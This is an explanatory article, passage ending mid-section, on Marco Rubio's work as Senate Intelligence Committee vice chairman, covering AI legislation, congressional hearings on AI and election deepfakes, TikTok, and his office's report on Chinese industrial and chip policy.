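# Marco Rubio as Senate Intelligence vice chair on China, AI competition and deepfakes

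## The vice chairman's office and the 2023 debate on regulating AI

Marco Rubio, a Republican, represented Florida in the US Senate from 2011 until January 2025, when he became Secretary of State. From 2021 he was vice chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which made him its senior minority-party member under the Democratic chairman, Mark Warner of Virginia. During his four years in that role, ChatGPT was released in late 2022 and Congress then debated whether to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Rubio argued that Congress should hold off on broad regulation, largely because he expected China and other rivals to press ahead whatever the United States did.

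### What a vice chairman can do

The Senate created the Intelligence Committee in 1976 to oversee the government's intelligence work. Its *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence*, which reprint the founding resolution, put it in charge of bills and budgets for the CIA, the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Agency and the intelligence arms of departments such as State. The list does not include commercial technology, so a general law on AI companies would mostly fall to other committees.

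The Senate minority leader picks the vice chairman at the start of each Congress. The vice chairman presides when the chairman is away, questions witnesses, can issue subpoenas that the committee has authorized, and approves staff appointments jointly with the chairman. Like every member, he can read all the papers the committee receives, including classified ones.

The vice chairman's powers are limited. The chairman calls the meetings, though five members can force one. The committee decides by majority vote and can only propose laws to the full Senate. A vice chairman cannot dictate an agency's policy.

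The vice chairman influences legislation most directly through the Intelligence Authorization Act, the yearly bill that authorizes spending by the intelligence agencies and gives them rules and reporting duties. The chairman and vice chairman draft it together. For example, the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022) shows Warner offering the text for himself and Rubio.

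### AI in the authorization bills

AI appeared in the annual intelligence authorization bills every year from 2022 on. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Fact Sheet on Fiscal Year 2023 Intelligence Authorization Act* lists the adoption of emerging technologies as one of that act's main themes. The Senate Intelligence Committee's reports on the next two bills, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) and *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), give the sponsor of each amendment to the public text, which makes it possible to trace where most of the AI provisions came from.

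| Bill | AI provision | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Adds AI to a yearly assessment of China's economic and technological capabilities | Joint Warner–Rubio text |
| Fiscal 2024 | Requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies for buying, developing and using AI | Joint Warner–Rubio text |
| Fiscal 2024 | Requires a strategy to help companies and researchers warn agencies of security risks from AI | Amendment by Warner, with Martin Heinrich |
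| Fiscal 2025 | Requires procedures for sharing information on security threats to and from AI systems | Joint Warner–Rubio text |
| Fiscal 2025 | Sets up an AI Security Center in the National Security Agency | Joint Warner–Rubio text |
| Fiscal 2025 | Adds AI flaws to the national vulnerability database and creates a voluntary register of AI incidents | Joint Warner–Rubio text |
| Fiscal 2025 | Penalizes tampering with technical marks that show where machine-altered media came from | Amendment by Warner |

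Calling the provision "joint text" is an inference. No listed amendment accounts for it, so it was probably in the draft that Warner and Rubio brought to the committee. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, also revised emerging-technology parts of the fiscal 2025 bill, but the report does not specify which ones.

No AI provision is credited to Rubio alone. His own amendments dealt with subjects such as detainee flights from Guantanamo Bay, foreign money in ballot campaigns and terrorist groups. Those closest to AI concerned the Department of Energy's National Laboratories. In 2023 Rubio won a requirement to vet certain foreign visitors there, and in 2024 he won a bar on most nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, which the Secretary of Energy could waive. When the committee passed the 2024 measure, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes FY25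 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2024) included statements from both men, but only Warner's mentioned AI, while Rubio's singled out the laboratories.

The public record shows that Rubio co-wrote and voted for bills with AI provisions, at least one of which became law. Congress enacted the security center provision as part of the annual defence act, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*. In 2023 the committee also adopted nine amendments to the classified annex without publishing their sponsors' names, and Rubio may have contributed to some of them.

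### The hearing of 19 September 2023

Rubio's views on AI are clearer in his remarks. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the transcript of an open hearing with three witnesses. Benjamin Jensen studies military planning at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and teaches at Marine Corps University. Yann LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who follows Chinese AI.

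A phone call delayed Rubio, so he gave his opening statement after the others. He said earlier technology mostly let people do human things faster and more accurately. AI frightened people, he said, because it might do those things without them, and he did not know how anyone could hold it back. He also asked how a country could regulate a technology that crosses borders and on which it has no monopoly.

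Rubio was most troubled that the limits the United States set on its own use of AI could put it at a disadvantage. If the country were at war with an enemy that had "an AI general", American commanders bound by those limits might be unable to match its speed and precision. He saw the same problem in business, once AI chief executives start deciding where companies invest. He accepted that there could be a good moral case for limits, and that keeping them "may still be the right thing to do" despite the disadvantage.

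The seriousness of the dilemma depends on whether a faster machine decision is also a good one. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, pointed out that the military already has weapons which, once armed, respond to incoming threats because no person could decide in time. Jensen, who had run crisis games for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body, concluded that players were inclined to move faster even though this was not better, and that it was safer to know when to slow down. Both can be right, since there are only seconds to shoot down a missile, while a decision to escalate a war can often wait for an hour of debate. Rubio's worry therefore applies most to quick, narrow tasks and less to the general in his example.

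Rubio also warned about jobs. He said globalization and automation had already displaced workers and bred resentment around the world, and AI could do far more of the same. It could also reach professions that education had so far protected, he said, citing the Hollywood strike, which was driven partly by screenwriters' fear of being replaced. He wavered over whether this belonged in an intelligence hearing, saying that displacement "has national security implications" and, moments later, that it was not a national security matter. Ding later said that job losses could become a security problem if they were severe enough to split a country politically. Neither he nor LeCun would predict how many jobs AI would destroy or create.

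### War on a machine's bad advice

When his turn came to question the witnesses, Rubio set aside the contest over who has the best AI. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Every war starts with an analysis. Somebody judges, from the information and beliefs they hold, that an attack would succeed and that now is the time.
2. A government can use AI for that judgement without having the most advanced system. Whatever it has already may be enough to sway its leaders.
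3. Authoritarian governments tend to promote people who tell leaders what they want to hear, and to punish bad news.
4. Those same people produce the data that goes into the system, so the data may be wrong, sometimes on purpose.
5. The system then advises that the moment to invade has come, and the leader acts on it.

The argument matters for policy because an American lead in AI would not remove the danger. But Rubio left out a necessary step. Flattery misled rulers long before computers, so AI makes the danger worse only if a leader trusts the machine's answer more than the same answer from an adviser, or gets it sooner.

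Jensen agreed that models could add to a leader's misjudgement. He said the resulting risk of inadvertent escalation, a slide into wider war that nobody intended, might make even the early Cold War look secure. He recommended back-channel talks with authoritarian governments and a military strong enough that no model could easily rate it as weak. But he worried more about leaders who decide without models. He described Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the gamble of an isolated dictator reading imperial history, and thought models that bring in data might improve such a leader's judgement a little. This is the best objection to Rubio's argument, although it assumes the data are trustworthy, which Rubio doubted.

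Ding answered in terms of military accidents. He allowed that authoritarian rule might raise the risk, but pointed out that a US warship with the Aegis system, which collects information and identifies targets, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed about 300 people. (Ding placed this in the 1990s; it happened in 1988.) He added that China has a decent safety record in civil nuclear power and aviation. These examples usefully challenge the idea that closed systems always handle dangerous technology worse. They do not quite address Rubio's scenario, because the Aegis crew made a mistake about a target, while Rubio's dictator deliberately chooses war on bad advice.

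Rubio then asked how American agencies should build AI into their own analysis so that policymakers get accurate results and still weigh the human side. Ding advised keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews the system's output before anyone acts on it. That is sensible advice for an American analyst, but it would change little in Rubio's scenario, where the human in the loop is the leader who wants the war. Jensen was more specific in answering a later question from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. He wanted named people to certify models for particular kinds of question and, picking up Rubio's point, to attach confidence levels to the results.

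### Guardrails and open models

Warner shared some of Rubio's concern about rivals. He told LeCun that nobody wanted to "unilaterally disarm", but he did not think this justified going without guardrails. He said Congress had failed to put any on social media and should not repeat the mistake. He thought the most immediate harms were a loss of trust in elections and in financial markets, and he asked whether fraud committed with AI should carry heavier penalties. He also pressed the witnesses on whether companies alone should test their own models. Ding said no. Jensen suggested something like the Food and Drug Administration for AI, perhaps inside an existing agency. LeCun said regulation was appropriate for finished products such as driver-assistance systems.

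LeCun and Ding disagreed about open models, whose developers publish the trained system for others to download and adapt. LeCun compared basic AI models to the internet's underlying software and argued that openness would speed up progress, expose flaws and keep America ahead. He did not want the government to mandate openness or regulate it "out of existence". Ding, whose main theme was how slowly China spreads new technology through its economy, agreed that openness helps with basic infrastructure but was less convinced about it for specific, powerful models. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and sells access, it can set rules and refuse users, as OpenAI did with Chinese developers.

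Rubio took no side on this, although it is directly relevant to his question about a technology without borders. Once a company has published a model, an American rule cannot stop a foreign military from using it. Ding's approach would let the United States keep some control over who uses its systems, but it would slow sharing at home.

### The case for waiting

Rubio had already discussed domestic regulation that summer, when he took reporters' questions on 11 July 2023 after a classified AI briefing for all senators. Matt Laslo (2023) printed part of the exchange in *Marco Rubio calls for unregulated AI marketplace*. Rubio said the Department of Defense did not allow a machine to make a decision, and that he was open to putting that into law. He saw less need for new limits on companies, because laws on privacy, property and speech would apply whether a human or a machine broke them. Laslo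 objected that Congress had never dealt with data privacy. Rubio replied that companies would use the data to predict what people buy, and that they already did, but he did not name a law that restrains the practice.

The headline is the outlet's wording and goes further than the remarks it printed, because relying on existing law is different from wanting a market with no rules.

At the September hearing, Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, said the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons appeared to permit systems that select or engage targets with no human in the loop, and Jensen did not contradict him. If Heinrich's reading was right, the law on military AI that Rubio was open to in July would have put a new limit on American forces, the kind of limit he worried about two months later.

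Rubio did not attend the closed forum on AI regulation that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held with technology executives on 13 September. According to Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans*, he told reporters that the panel did not interest him and that big companies naturally favoured regulation because only they could afford to deal with regulators. He also objected to licensing AI products, since Washington would have no say over companies using AI in China or India and American firms could lose ground. Among other Republicans, however, Josh Hawley of Missouri thought licensing could be sensible, and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina had co-sponsored a bill for it.

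On 25 September, six days after the hearing, The Washington Times (2023) published Rubio's fullest statement, an op-ed. He began by granting that the federal government has a "legitimate and necessary role" in regulating new technology, because companies' interests and the nation's do not always match. But he argued against comprehensive regulation passed in a hurry by a Congress that had barely thought about AI before ChatGPT. He foresaw three possible results. The law might work by luck, which he thought about as likely as Vladimir Putin admitting error over Ukraine. It might serve special interests, with firms such as Meta and X best placed to benefit. Or it might stifle American innovation and give adversaries the lead, which he called the worst outcome, since China's army could then be months or years ahead of the Pentagon.

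LeCun gave these fears some support at the hearing, saying that European start-ups and industry were largely united against the European Union's draft AI law. Ding, however, disputed that regulation must slow a country down. He said it might do so at first, but an unsafe technology can provoke a backlash, and sensible rules could lead to wider use in the long run. Rubio's three outcomes also leave out a narrower kind of law. Cornyn had asked why Congress should regulate AI at all when it could regulate the sectors that use it, and Ding thought that was a good place to start.

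Rubio proposed two narrow steps. He wanted to prohibit joint ventures and technology transfer (the movement of know-how or equipment to another country) involving foreign adversaries and, more tentatively, to require disclosure of AI-generated content. The disclosure requirement fits with the alarm about deepfakes (convincing AI fakes of real people) in an earlier Washington Examiner op-ed, which Israel National News reported. It would also impose a new duty on companies, which goes beyond what he had said in July.

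In the op-ed, Rubio advised care and patience on everything else, but he named no date, level of capability or type of harm that would change his mind. One of his reasons for waiting could expire, since senators can learn about AI. The others have no obvious end, because the technology keeps changing, large firms will always cope with regulators more easily than small ones, and China will remain a competitor. Taken at face value, they would justify waiting indefinitely, which is not what Rubio claimed to want.

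Rubio's own arguments suggest some tests for when to legislate. If existing law is enough, as he said in July, then a serious harm that no existing law covers would be a reason to act. If the trouble is that Congress does not know what it is regulating, it could start with problems it can define. Angus King, an independent from Maine, asked the witnesses for a short list of problems for Congress to solve. But waiting for a harm is also risky. Warner told the hearing that Congress might be only "an event or two" away from overreacting to an AI attack on financial markets, and a law written in reaction to such an attack would probably be the hasty kind that Rubio wanted to avoid.

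## Deepfakes and foreign influence: who tells voters a video is fake?

Rubio had worried about deepfakes for much longer than about chatbots. In July 2018, more than two years before he became vice chairman, he spoke about them at two Washington research institutes. *‘Deep Fake’ Technology Is a Threat to National Security* (del Guidice, 2018) reports his remarks at one of them, the Heritage Foundation. He said that a country once needed aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons to threaten the United States, but that a very realistic fake video might soon be enough. He thought most viewers would believe such a video, and that one shown a night or two before a vote could change the result.

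FCW's *Rubio warns on 'deep fakes' in disinformation campaigns* reports that Rubio asked an Atlantic Council audience to imagine a video, released on the eve of an election, of himself or Warner saying something they had never said. By the time the victim proved it was fake, he said, it would be too late. Rubio had few remedies in 2018. He wanted editors, producers and politicians to learn what the technology could do, and he admitted that he did not have all the answers.

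Rubio returned to the subject in May 2023 in a Washington Examiner op-ed, *America isn’t ready for the era of AI national security threats*. It opens with a deepfake in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to surrender to Russia. Rubio dated the video to 15 March 2023, but most accounts place it in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began. Viewers and moderators quickly spotted the fake, but Rubio expected better ones to follow, such as footage of the White House announcing a military draft. He also feared that foreign governments would produce propaganda faster and tailor it to important groups of voters.

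The op-ed gives two reasons for doubting that government could cope. The first is that the only real experts on large language models worked for the companies that built them, a gap in government expertise that hiring and training could close. The second is distrust, which hiring and training would do little to reduce. Rubio wrote that Democrats had used the label of disinformation to suppress views they disliked, and that former intelligence officials had helped the media silence a damaging story about the Biden family.

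### The hearing of 15 May 2024

A year later Rubio put the problem to the officials who would have to deal with it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (2025) is the transcript of an open hearing with three witnesses. They were Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence; Jen Easterly, who ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their voting systems; and Larissa Knapp of the FBI. (One page inside the transcript carries the date 23 February 2024, which is wrong. The cover has 15 May, and Haines (2024), in *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*, gives the same date.)

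Rubio first divided threats to an election into two kinds. Election interference meant attacks on voting systems, such as hacking a voter database or tampering with a state's unofficial early results. Foreign influence meant propaganda, which is old but now spreads faster and is more convincing. He considered interference technically difficult but politically simpler than influence, because hackers threaten Republican and Democratic states alike, while a warning about a fake video usually helps one candidate.

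Rubio compared a disinformation campaign to a hurricane. When a hurricane approaches, the National Hurricane Center puts meteorologists on the air, and people of both parties take precautions. Rubio did not know who would do the same for disinformation. He described a very convincing video, released 72 hours before election day, in which a candidate for Congress makes a racist comment or does something horrifying. He wanted to know who would tell voters it was fake, and how that person or agency could avoid the charge that the government was meddling in the election.

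Telling voters that a video is fake is harder than forecasting the weather because few voters can check an official finding about a video, particularly if it rests on secret intelligence. With a hurricane forecast, anyone can see afterwards whether the storm arrived.

Haines described a real case similar to Rubio's scenario. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared online in which a candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. It soon became clear that the recording was fake, but Slovak law restricts campaigning and media commentary in the 48 hours before the polls open, so news organizations and the government struggled to get the correction out. The candidate lost a very close election, but that doesn't show whether the recording decided it.

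### "I could be the person"

Rubio based his questions to Haines on a news report, Lyngaas's *Biden officials confront limits of federal response in exercise*, which cited four people familiar with a drill held in the White House Situation Room in December 2023. The second-ranking officials of the FBI, the CIA and the departments of Justice and Homeland Security had to respond to a scenario in which Chinese operatives had made a fake AI video of a Senate candidate destroying ballots. They discussed it for nearly an hour, including what to tell the public if they were not sure that China was responsible. Nobody offered to have their agency take the lead in telling the public, and they preferred to leave that to state election officials.

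Officials had reasons to be reluctant to warn the public about a deepfake. A warning could spread the fake further, and if an American turned out to be involved, the government might appear to be restricting speech. But the threat was plausible. CNN (2024) reported that the National Security Agency had earlier collected intelligence on China's and Iran's ability to make deepfakes.

Rubio asked what would happen if a fake recording of him plotting to steal ballots came out six days before a vote. (In 2025, someone used AI to impersonate him.) Haines said she had not been at the exercise but understood that the report described the discussion inaccurately. She did not say what it had got wrong. She assured Rubio that there would be a public statement and gave as the model 2020, when her predecessor, John Ratcliffe, and other officials publicly exposed an Iranian operation that had sent threatening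 emails to voters.

Rubio pressed Haines on who exactly would speak. "I could be the person that goes out and makes that determination," Haines replied, adding that a state or local official might sometimes be better placed to go first. When Rubio asked who would decide that, she cited the notification framework.

The notification framework was the interagency process for handling intelligence about a foreign influence operation aimed at an election. From Haines's testimony and the news report, it worked roughly like this:

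1. An agency collects intelligence about a foreign operation.
2. An interagency group considers whom to tell. Usually it informs only the target, in private.
3. The group can recommend a public warning if that would make the operation less effective. It must weigh the risk of giving the fake more publicity, and it must leave partisan politics out of the decision.
4. If the warning is public, the group also considers who should deliver it.

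Angus King called the framework "a bureaucratic nightmare" and said a notification in February was no use after a November election. Haines answered that the group could now decide within 48 hours and was trying to shorten that. In Rubio's scenario, a 48-hour decision would still leave only one day for the correction to reach voters, many of whom would already have voted.

Rubio did not get the clear answer he wanted, because Haines had not said that any one official was responsible for speaking first. It was also unclear how the framework would handle a fake of unknown origin, since it started from intelligence about a foreign operation. Her example, a video about an invented CIA-backed troll farm that the CIA had denounced that day, did not settle this. Officials already suspected Storm-1516, a Russian-affiliated group, and the CIA knew firsthand whether it supported such a farm. Warner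 ended by asking for a process that would decide in advance who would speak, at least for the last weeks of a campaign.

### Detection, attribution and belief

Rubio's scenario contains three separate problems:

- Detection: is the recording genuine?
- Attribution: who made it or spread it?
- Belief: will voters accept the answer from the person who gives it?

Haines was fairly confident that the intelligence agencies could detect fakes. They had a group of specialists who used forensic software from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and state and local officials could ask for help through the FBI. Identifying who made a fake was harder. Knapp said it takes time to trace its origin, gather intelligence and serve legal process, and she would not promise an answer before an election deadline. Foreign governments also work through marketing and public relations firms, which makes the governments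 harder to identify. Haines said such firms had helped manipulate information in at least 48 countries in 2020.

Rubio concluded that in the last days of a campaign, officials should announce that a video is fake even if they cannot say who made it. He had no similar answer for how to get voters to believe them. He expected some Trump supporters to assume Haines was helping Joe Biden if she declared a damaging video of him fake, and the reverse if the video showed Trump.

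Rubio's example was the laptop of Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. In October 2020 the New York Post published a story based on material from the laptop, and 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter about it. Rubio said the letter had claimed the story had all the hallmarks of a Russian disinformation campaign, which it turned out not to be. Haines remembered the letter saying only that the signers' experience made them deeply suspicious. James Risch, an Idaho Republican, thought the signers had gone further than that. Rubio accepted that they had left government, but he said their old titles still carried weight, and part of the country now believed that the intelligence agencies had interfered. Those people would be suspicious of a warning in 2024 even if it were correct.

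The letter helps explain the distrust, but it also shows why accuracy matters, because it cast mistaken suspicion on genuine material. An agency that wrongly called a real video fake could do more harm than one that said nothing.

Rubio also overstated the letter's effect. He brought it up again on 18 September 2024, when the committee questioned technology companies, and said the effort to silence the Post had rested on it. But Facebook and Twitter acted on 14 October 2020, the day the story appeared and five days before the letter came out. The hearing transcript, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Foreign Threats to Elections in 2024* (2025), also shows that the companies behaved differently. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said Facebook had reduced the story's prominence for a few days so that fact-checkers could examine it, which they never did. Kent Walker of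 Google said his company had investigated and left the story up.

### Disclosing the source

At the May hearing, King proposed that if intelligence showed a message came from a foreign source, the government should tell voters at once, whether or not the message was true, and let them judge it. He did not want the government to be "the truth police". He said nobody may wear a bag over their head at a Maine town meeting because listeners weigh who is speaking as well as what they say.

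This approach is most useful when foreign accounts amplify opinions that Americans already hold. An argument against aid to Ukraine isn't fake, but voters may want to know that Russia is promoting it. Rubio objected that people who had held the view for years would then look like Russian agents. He preferred general statements about what foreign governments were doing and why. Warner wanted officials to go further when they had proof. If Cuban spies had made it appear that millions of Floridians held some view, he said, Floridians ought to know. Rubio, who was on the Florida ballot in 2022, had just cited an intelligence finding that Cuba had tried to damage particular candidates in the state that year.

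King's approach does not help when the government does not know who made a fake. With no source to disclose, it would have to stay silent during the hours when a warning mattered most. Officials could also call a video fake without policing political truth in general. The accuracy of a candidate's claim about taxes may be a matter of argument, but whether a recording is genuine is a much narrower question that forensic specialists can investigate.

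The harder case is a fake that an American may have made. When Risch asked about false statements by former American officials, Haines said it was not her job to correct them. Warner also doubted that an intelligence director should comment on domestic statements, and thought that would probably be the FBI's job.

The companies had a clearer answer in September. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked what they would do about a deepfake of a candidate that they could show was fake but could not firmly attribute to a foreign actor. Clegg said Meta would label it and could also limit its circulation. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, favoured labelling it and notifying the public, and Walker said Google would also inform the FBI's foreign influence task force. But Smith wanted confidence "approaching certainty" before anyone acted. X, formerly Twitter, had not sent a witness.

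Rubio did not object to removing invented content, and said companies should take down the copies of the Washington Post and Fox News websites that Russian operators had built. He was much more suspicious of fact-checkers who ruled on political claims. He asked Clegg what would now happen to someone who suggested that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory, since people had once lost their accounts for saying so. Clegg said Meta still relied on independent fact-checkers but had learned to resist government pressure. He later said that it no longer demoted stories the way it had demoted the laptop story.

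### The fakes of autumn 2024

On the afternoon of 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election, a video spread online that supposedly came from Bucks County, Pennsylvania. It shows a person opening envelopes, tearing up ballots marked for Trump, and leaving those marked for Kamala Harris (Michigan Public, 2024). It resembled the White House drill, except that the person destroying ballots was supposed to be an election worker, not a candidate.

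The county responded first. Bucks County's *Board of Elections Issues Bipartisan Statement on Fake Ballot Video* (2024), published the same afternoon, called the video fake and said that the envelope and materials were not the county's and that the board had reported the video to the FBI and state authorities. Officials were countering the video within three hours, according to AP.

The local Republican committee agreed with the county that the video was fake. In a statement quoted in Check Your Fact's *Video Showing Bucks County Election Worker Ripping Up Ballots Is Fake* (2024), it pointed out that the envelopes were the wrong shade of green and had no return address, and that no county election employee matched the person shown. Pennsylvania's secretary of state, Al Schmidt, told an audience that anyone experienced with mail ballots could spot the fake "a mile away" but that most people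 could not, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported.

The next day, ODNI (2024), the office Haines led, said in a joint statement with the FBI and CISA that Russian actors had "manufactured and amplified" the video, and noted that local officials had already debunked it. The attribution may have come this quickly because the culprits were familiar. Tuquero (2024), in *Video doesn't show election worker ripping ballots in a Pennsylvania county*, reported that a media forensics expert had linked the video to Storm-1516, the group Haines had named in May.

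Neither the county's statement nor the federal one mentions AI. Flaws in the paper and envelopes gave the video away, which suggests that somebody filmed a performance with printed props rather than making a deepfake. However, the same account had posted a deepfake about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, according to *Video Showing Destruction of Bucks County Ballot Is Fake* (2024).

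On 1 November, four days before the vote, ODNI (2024) and its partners attributed two more videos to Russian influence actors. One showed people claiming to be from Haiti and to be voting illegally in several Georgia counties, a claim Georgia's secretary of state had already refuted. The other falsely accused someone associated with the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an entertainer. This statement did not mention AI either.

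In Bucks County and Georgia, the officials closest to the facts spoke first, and the federal agencies followed with a joint statement. Haines had suggested that order in May, and the participants in the drill had reportedly preferred it. In Bucks County it also made the denial easier to believe, because local Republicans were rejecting a video that seemed to confirm their own side's fears of fraud.

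The fake in Rubio's scenario would be harder to debunk, because a county can check its own envelopes but not what a senator said in a private room, and the rival campaign would have little reason to help. Officials also named a culprit in all three cases, so they don't show what the government would do with a fake it could not attribute. In 2025, the federal government closed offices that countered foreign influence.

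### TikTok and the control of an algorithm

A foreign government can also influence people by controlling which genuine videos they see. Rubio feared that China could do this through TikTok. Although he was wary of broad AI regulation, he introduced a bill in December 2022 to ban the app.

Rubio gave his reasons at the committee's annual threat hearing on 11 March 2024, transcribed in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025). TikTok's recommendation algorithm learns what each person likes from what they watch. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, owns the algorithm and needs access to users' data to run it, so Rubio thought it made no difference where TikTok stored the data.

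He then asked Christopher Wray, the FBI director, whether Chinese law would require ByteDance to hand over the data if the Communist Party wanted it. He also asked whether the company would have to change the algorithm if the party wanted to hurt or help an American candidate, or to set Americans against each other. Wray answered each time that this was his understanding, and added that such operations are extremely difficult to detect.

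Wray confirmed what China could order, but did not say that it had done so. In September James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, offered some circumstantial evidence. He cited a comparison in which Instagram had 80 times as much content as TikTok on Tiananmen Square, and 180 times as much on the Hong Kong protests. Gaps that large are suspicious, but they could partly reflect differences in who uses the apps and how long each app has existed. Lankford did not say whether the comparison had allowed for this.

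King's remedy of disclosing the source would be little use here, because Americans might have made all the videos and the influence would lie in how often each one appeared. Forcing a sale avoids the need to catch each act of manipulation. Congress chose that course in spring 2024, when it voted to make ByteDance sell TikTok. Klepper and Tucker (2024), in *Senators grill top U.S. intelligence officials about how they’ll stop AI-armed adversaries*, noted that members had cited the app's ties to China.

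The law was milder than an outright ban because it let TikTok continue under a new owner. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Rubio had told the March hearing that the problem was "not TikTok or the videos" but the Chinese-controlled system that chose them, so a sale would meet his objection only if ByteDance also gave up control of the algorithm.

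## Chinese technology and American industry: the 2024 report and the push for tighter controls

Rubio objected to TikTok because a Chinese company controlled software that Americans use every day. His larger worry was who makes the world's ships, cars, robots and computer chips. His Senate office explained this worry most fully in *The World China Made*, published in September 2024, two months before the presidential election.

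The report came from Rubio's personal office, so it is not a finding of the Intelligence Committee. It cites public statistics, news articles and think-tank studies, but no classified papers, which a vice chairman can read. In his signed foreword, Rubio called China the most powerful adversary the United States had faced in living memory, partly because it controls the world's largest industrial base. He blamed American weakness on overregulation, free trade with adversaries and the "Biden-Harris Administration".

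### Made in China 2025

The report evaluates Made in China 2025, which the Chinese government announced in May 2015. The plan described Chinese manufacturing as "large but not strong" because it depended on other countries for key technologies and had few respected brands. It designated ten high-technology industries for state support. A companion document, the Green Book, set more than 250 targets, such as Chinese firms' share of the domestic market. The plan alarmed foreign manufacturers because it aimed to replace their sales in China and compete with them abroad. Chinese officials stopped mentioning it in 2019, but Rubio's office argued that the policy continued under new slogans.

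The office had first examined the plan in February 2019, in *Made in China 2025 and the Future of American Industry*. That report compared the two countries' shares of world exports in 32 groups of high-value goods and found that by 2017 China had nearly caught up in some. The 2024 update shows China ahead, with its share still rising. Export shares are only a rough guide to who has mastered a technology, because they count the full price of a product, including its foreign parts. If China exported its C919 airliner, the whole price would count as Chinese, although Chinese state media admit that 40 per cent of the components are imported.

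In 2024 the office judged that China led the world in four of the ten industries, had made substantial progress in five and had fallen short in one. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a later evaluation by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, examined whether China had met its own targets. The commission advises Congress and does not necessarily endorse the staff members' views.

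| Industry | Did China lead the world? (Rubio's office, 2024) | Did China meet its targets? (commission staff, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Yes | Mostly |
| Energy and power equipment | Yes | Mostly |
| Shipbuilding | Yes | Mostly |
| High-speed rail | Yes | Fell short on exports |
| Biotechnology | Not yet | Mostly, counting medical devices |
| Aerospace and aviation | Not yet | Mostly in space, mixed in aviation |
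| Semiconductors | Not yet | Mixed, with the main targets missed |
| New materials | Not yet | Mixed |
| Robots and machine tools | Not yet | Fell short |
| Agricultural machinery | No | Fell short |

The two evaluations mostly agree. They can differ on an industry like rail, because China has more high-speed track than the rest of the world combined but has sold fewer trains abroad than it planned.

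### The chip chapter

*The World China Made* never mentions AI by name. The Chinese plan's list begins with "next-generation information technology", which includes software, but Rubio's office narrowed this to semiconductors. The chip chapter is the most relevant to AI because, as Blaugher and colleagues explain, computing power has become a key ingredient of AI and depends on advanced chips.

The Chinese state may have spent more than $150 billion on chips in a decade. Some of it was wasted. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group, overextended itself, and its decline led to corruption investigations. But the money helped build Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes memory chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes processors. This spending matters for AI because it lets Chinese chipmakers keep trying after failures that would bankrupt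 a private company.

In 2023 the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei released a smartphone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. The term "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing, and a lower number generally means more computing for the same area and power. Export controls had cut SMIC off from the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, so it pushed older machines to their limits. Rubio's office doubted whether this method could produce enough working chips to be profitable. The number of working chips matters even more for AI than for phones, because training a large model can take many thousands of processors.

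The office also found that China still relied on a handful of Western firms for lithography machines and chip design software. China had aimed to supply half of its own chipmaking equipment by 2020, but Blaugher and colleagues reported that it supplied only about 16 per cent in late 2024. They thought export controls had probably added to the delay, and reported that many analysts put China at least two years behind the leading edge. Equipment is a good target for controls because lithography machines are much harder to smuggle than chips, which fit in a suitcase, and need their makers' engineers to keep them running.

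China is much stronger in older chips. Blaugher and colleagues found that its share of world capacity for older processor chips rose from 19 per cent in 2015 to 33 per cent in 2023. These chips are of little use for training large AI models, but cars, aircraft and weapons depend on them, as would many machines that AI might control. A country that dominated their production could threaten to withhold them. Rubio's office also cited a forecast that as much as 80 per cent of capacity in one range of older chips could be in mainland China and Taiwan within the decade, though this is a poor measure of China's own strength because China does not control Taiwan.

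The chapter is also wrong to describe both Amkor Technology and JCET Group, two of the four largest companies that assemble, test and package chips, as Chinese. JCET is Chinese, but Amkor is an American company based in Arizona, with most of its factories in Asia. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department had offered Amkor up to $400 million towards a plant in Arizona. The mistake exaggerates Chinese ownership of the industry, although the office was right that most of the work happens in Asia. Packaging also matters more for AI than the chapter's description of it as "typically low-value" suggests, because the best AI processors need advanced packaging to connect them to fast memory.

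### Papers, rankings and robots

Rubio's office used three main measures to argue that China no longer just copies others.

China led in 37 of the 44 critical technologies tracked by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. The United States led in the other seven, mostly in computing, vaccines and space. ASPI's tracker measures which countries publish the most highly cited papers and have the leading research institutions. It does not measure whether anyone can turn the research into a product. The office's chapter on materials shows the difference. ASPI put China first in all ten materials fields, but Yong Gan, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, placed the country in the second tier and complained that it had made no major breakthroughs.

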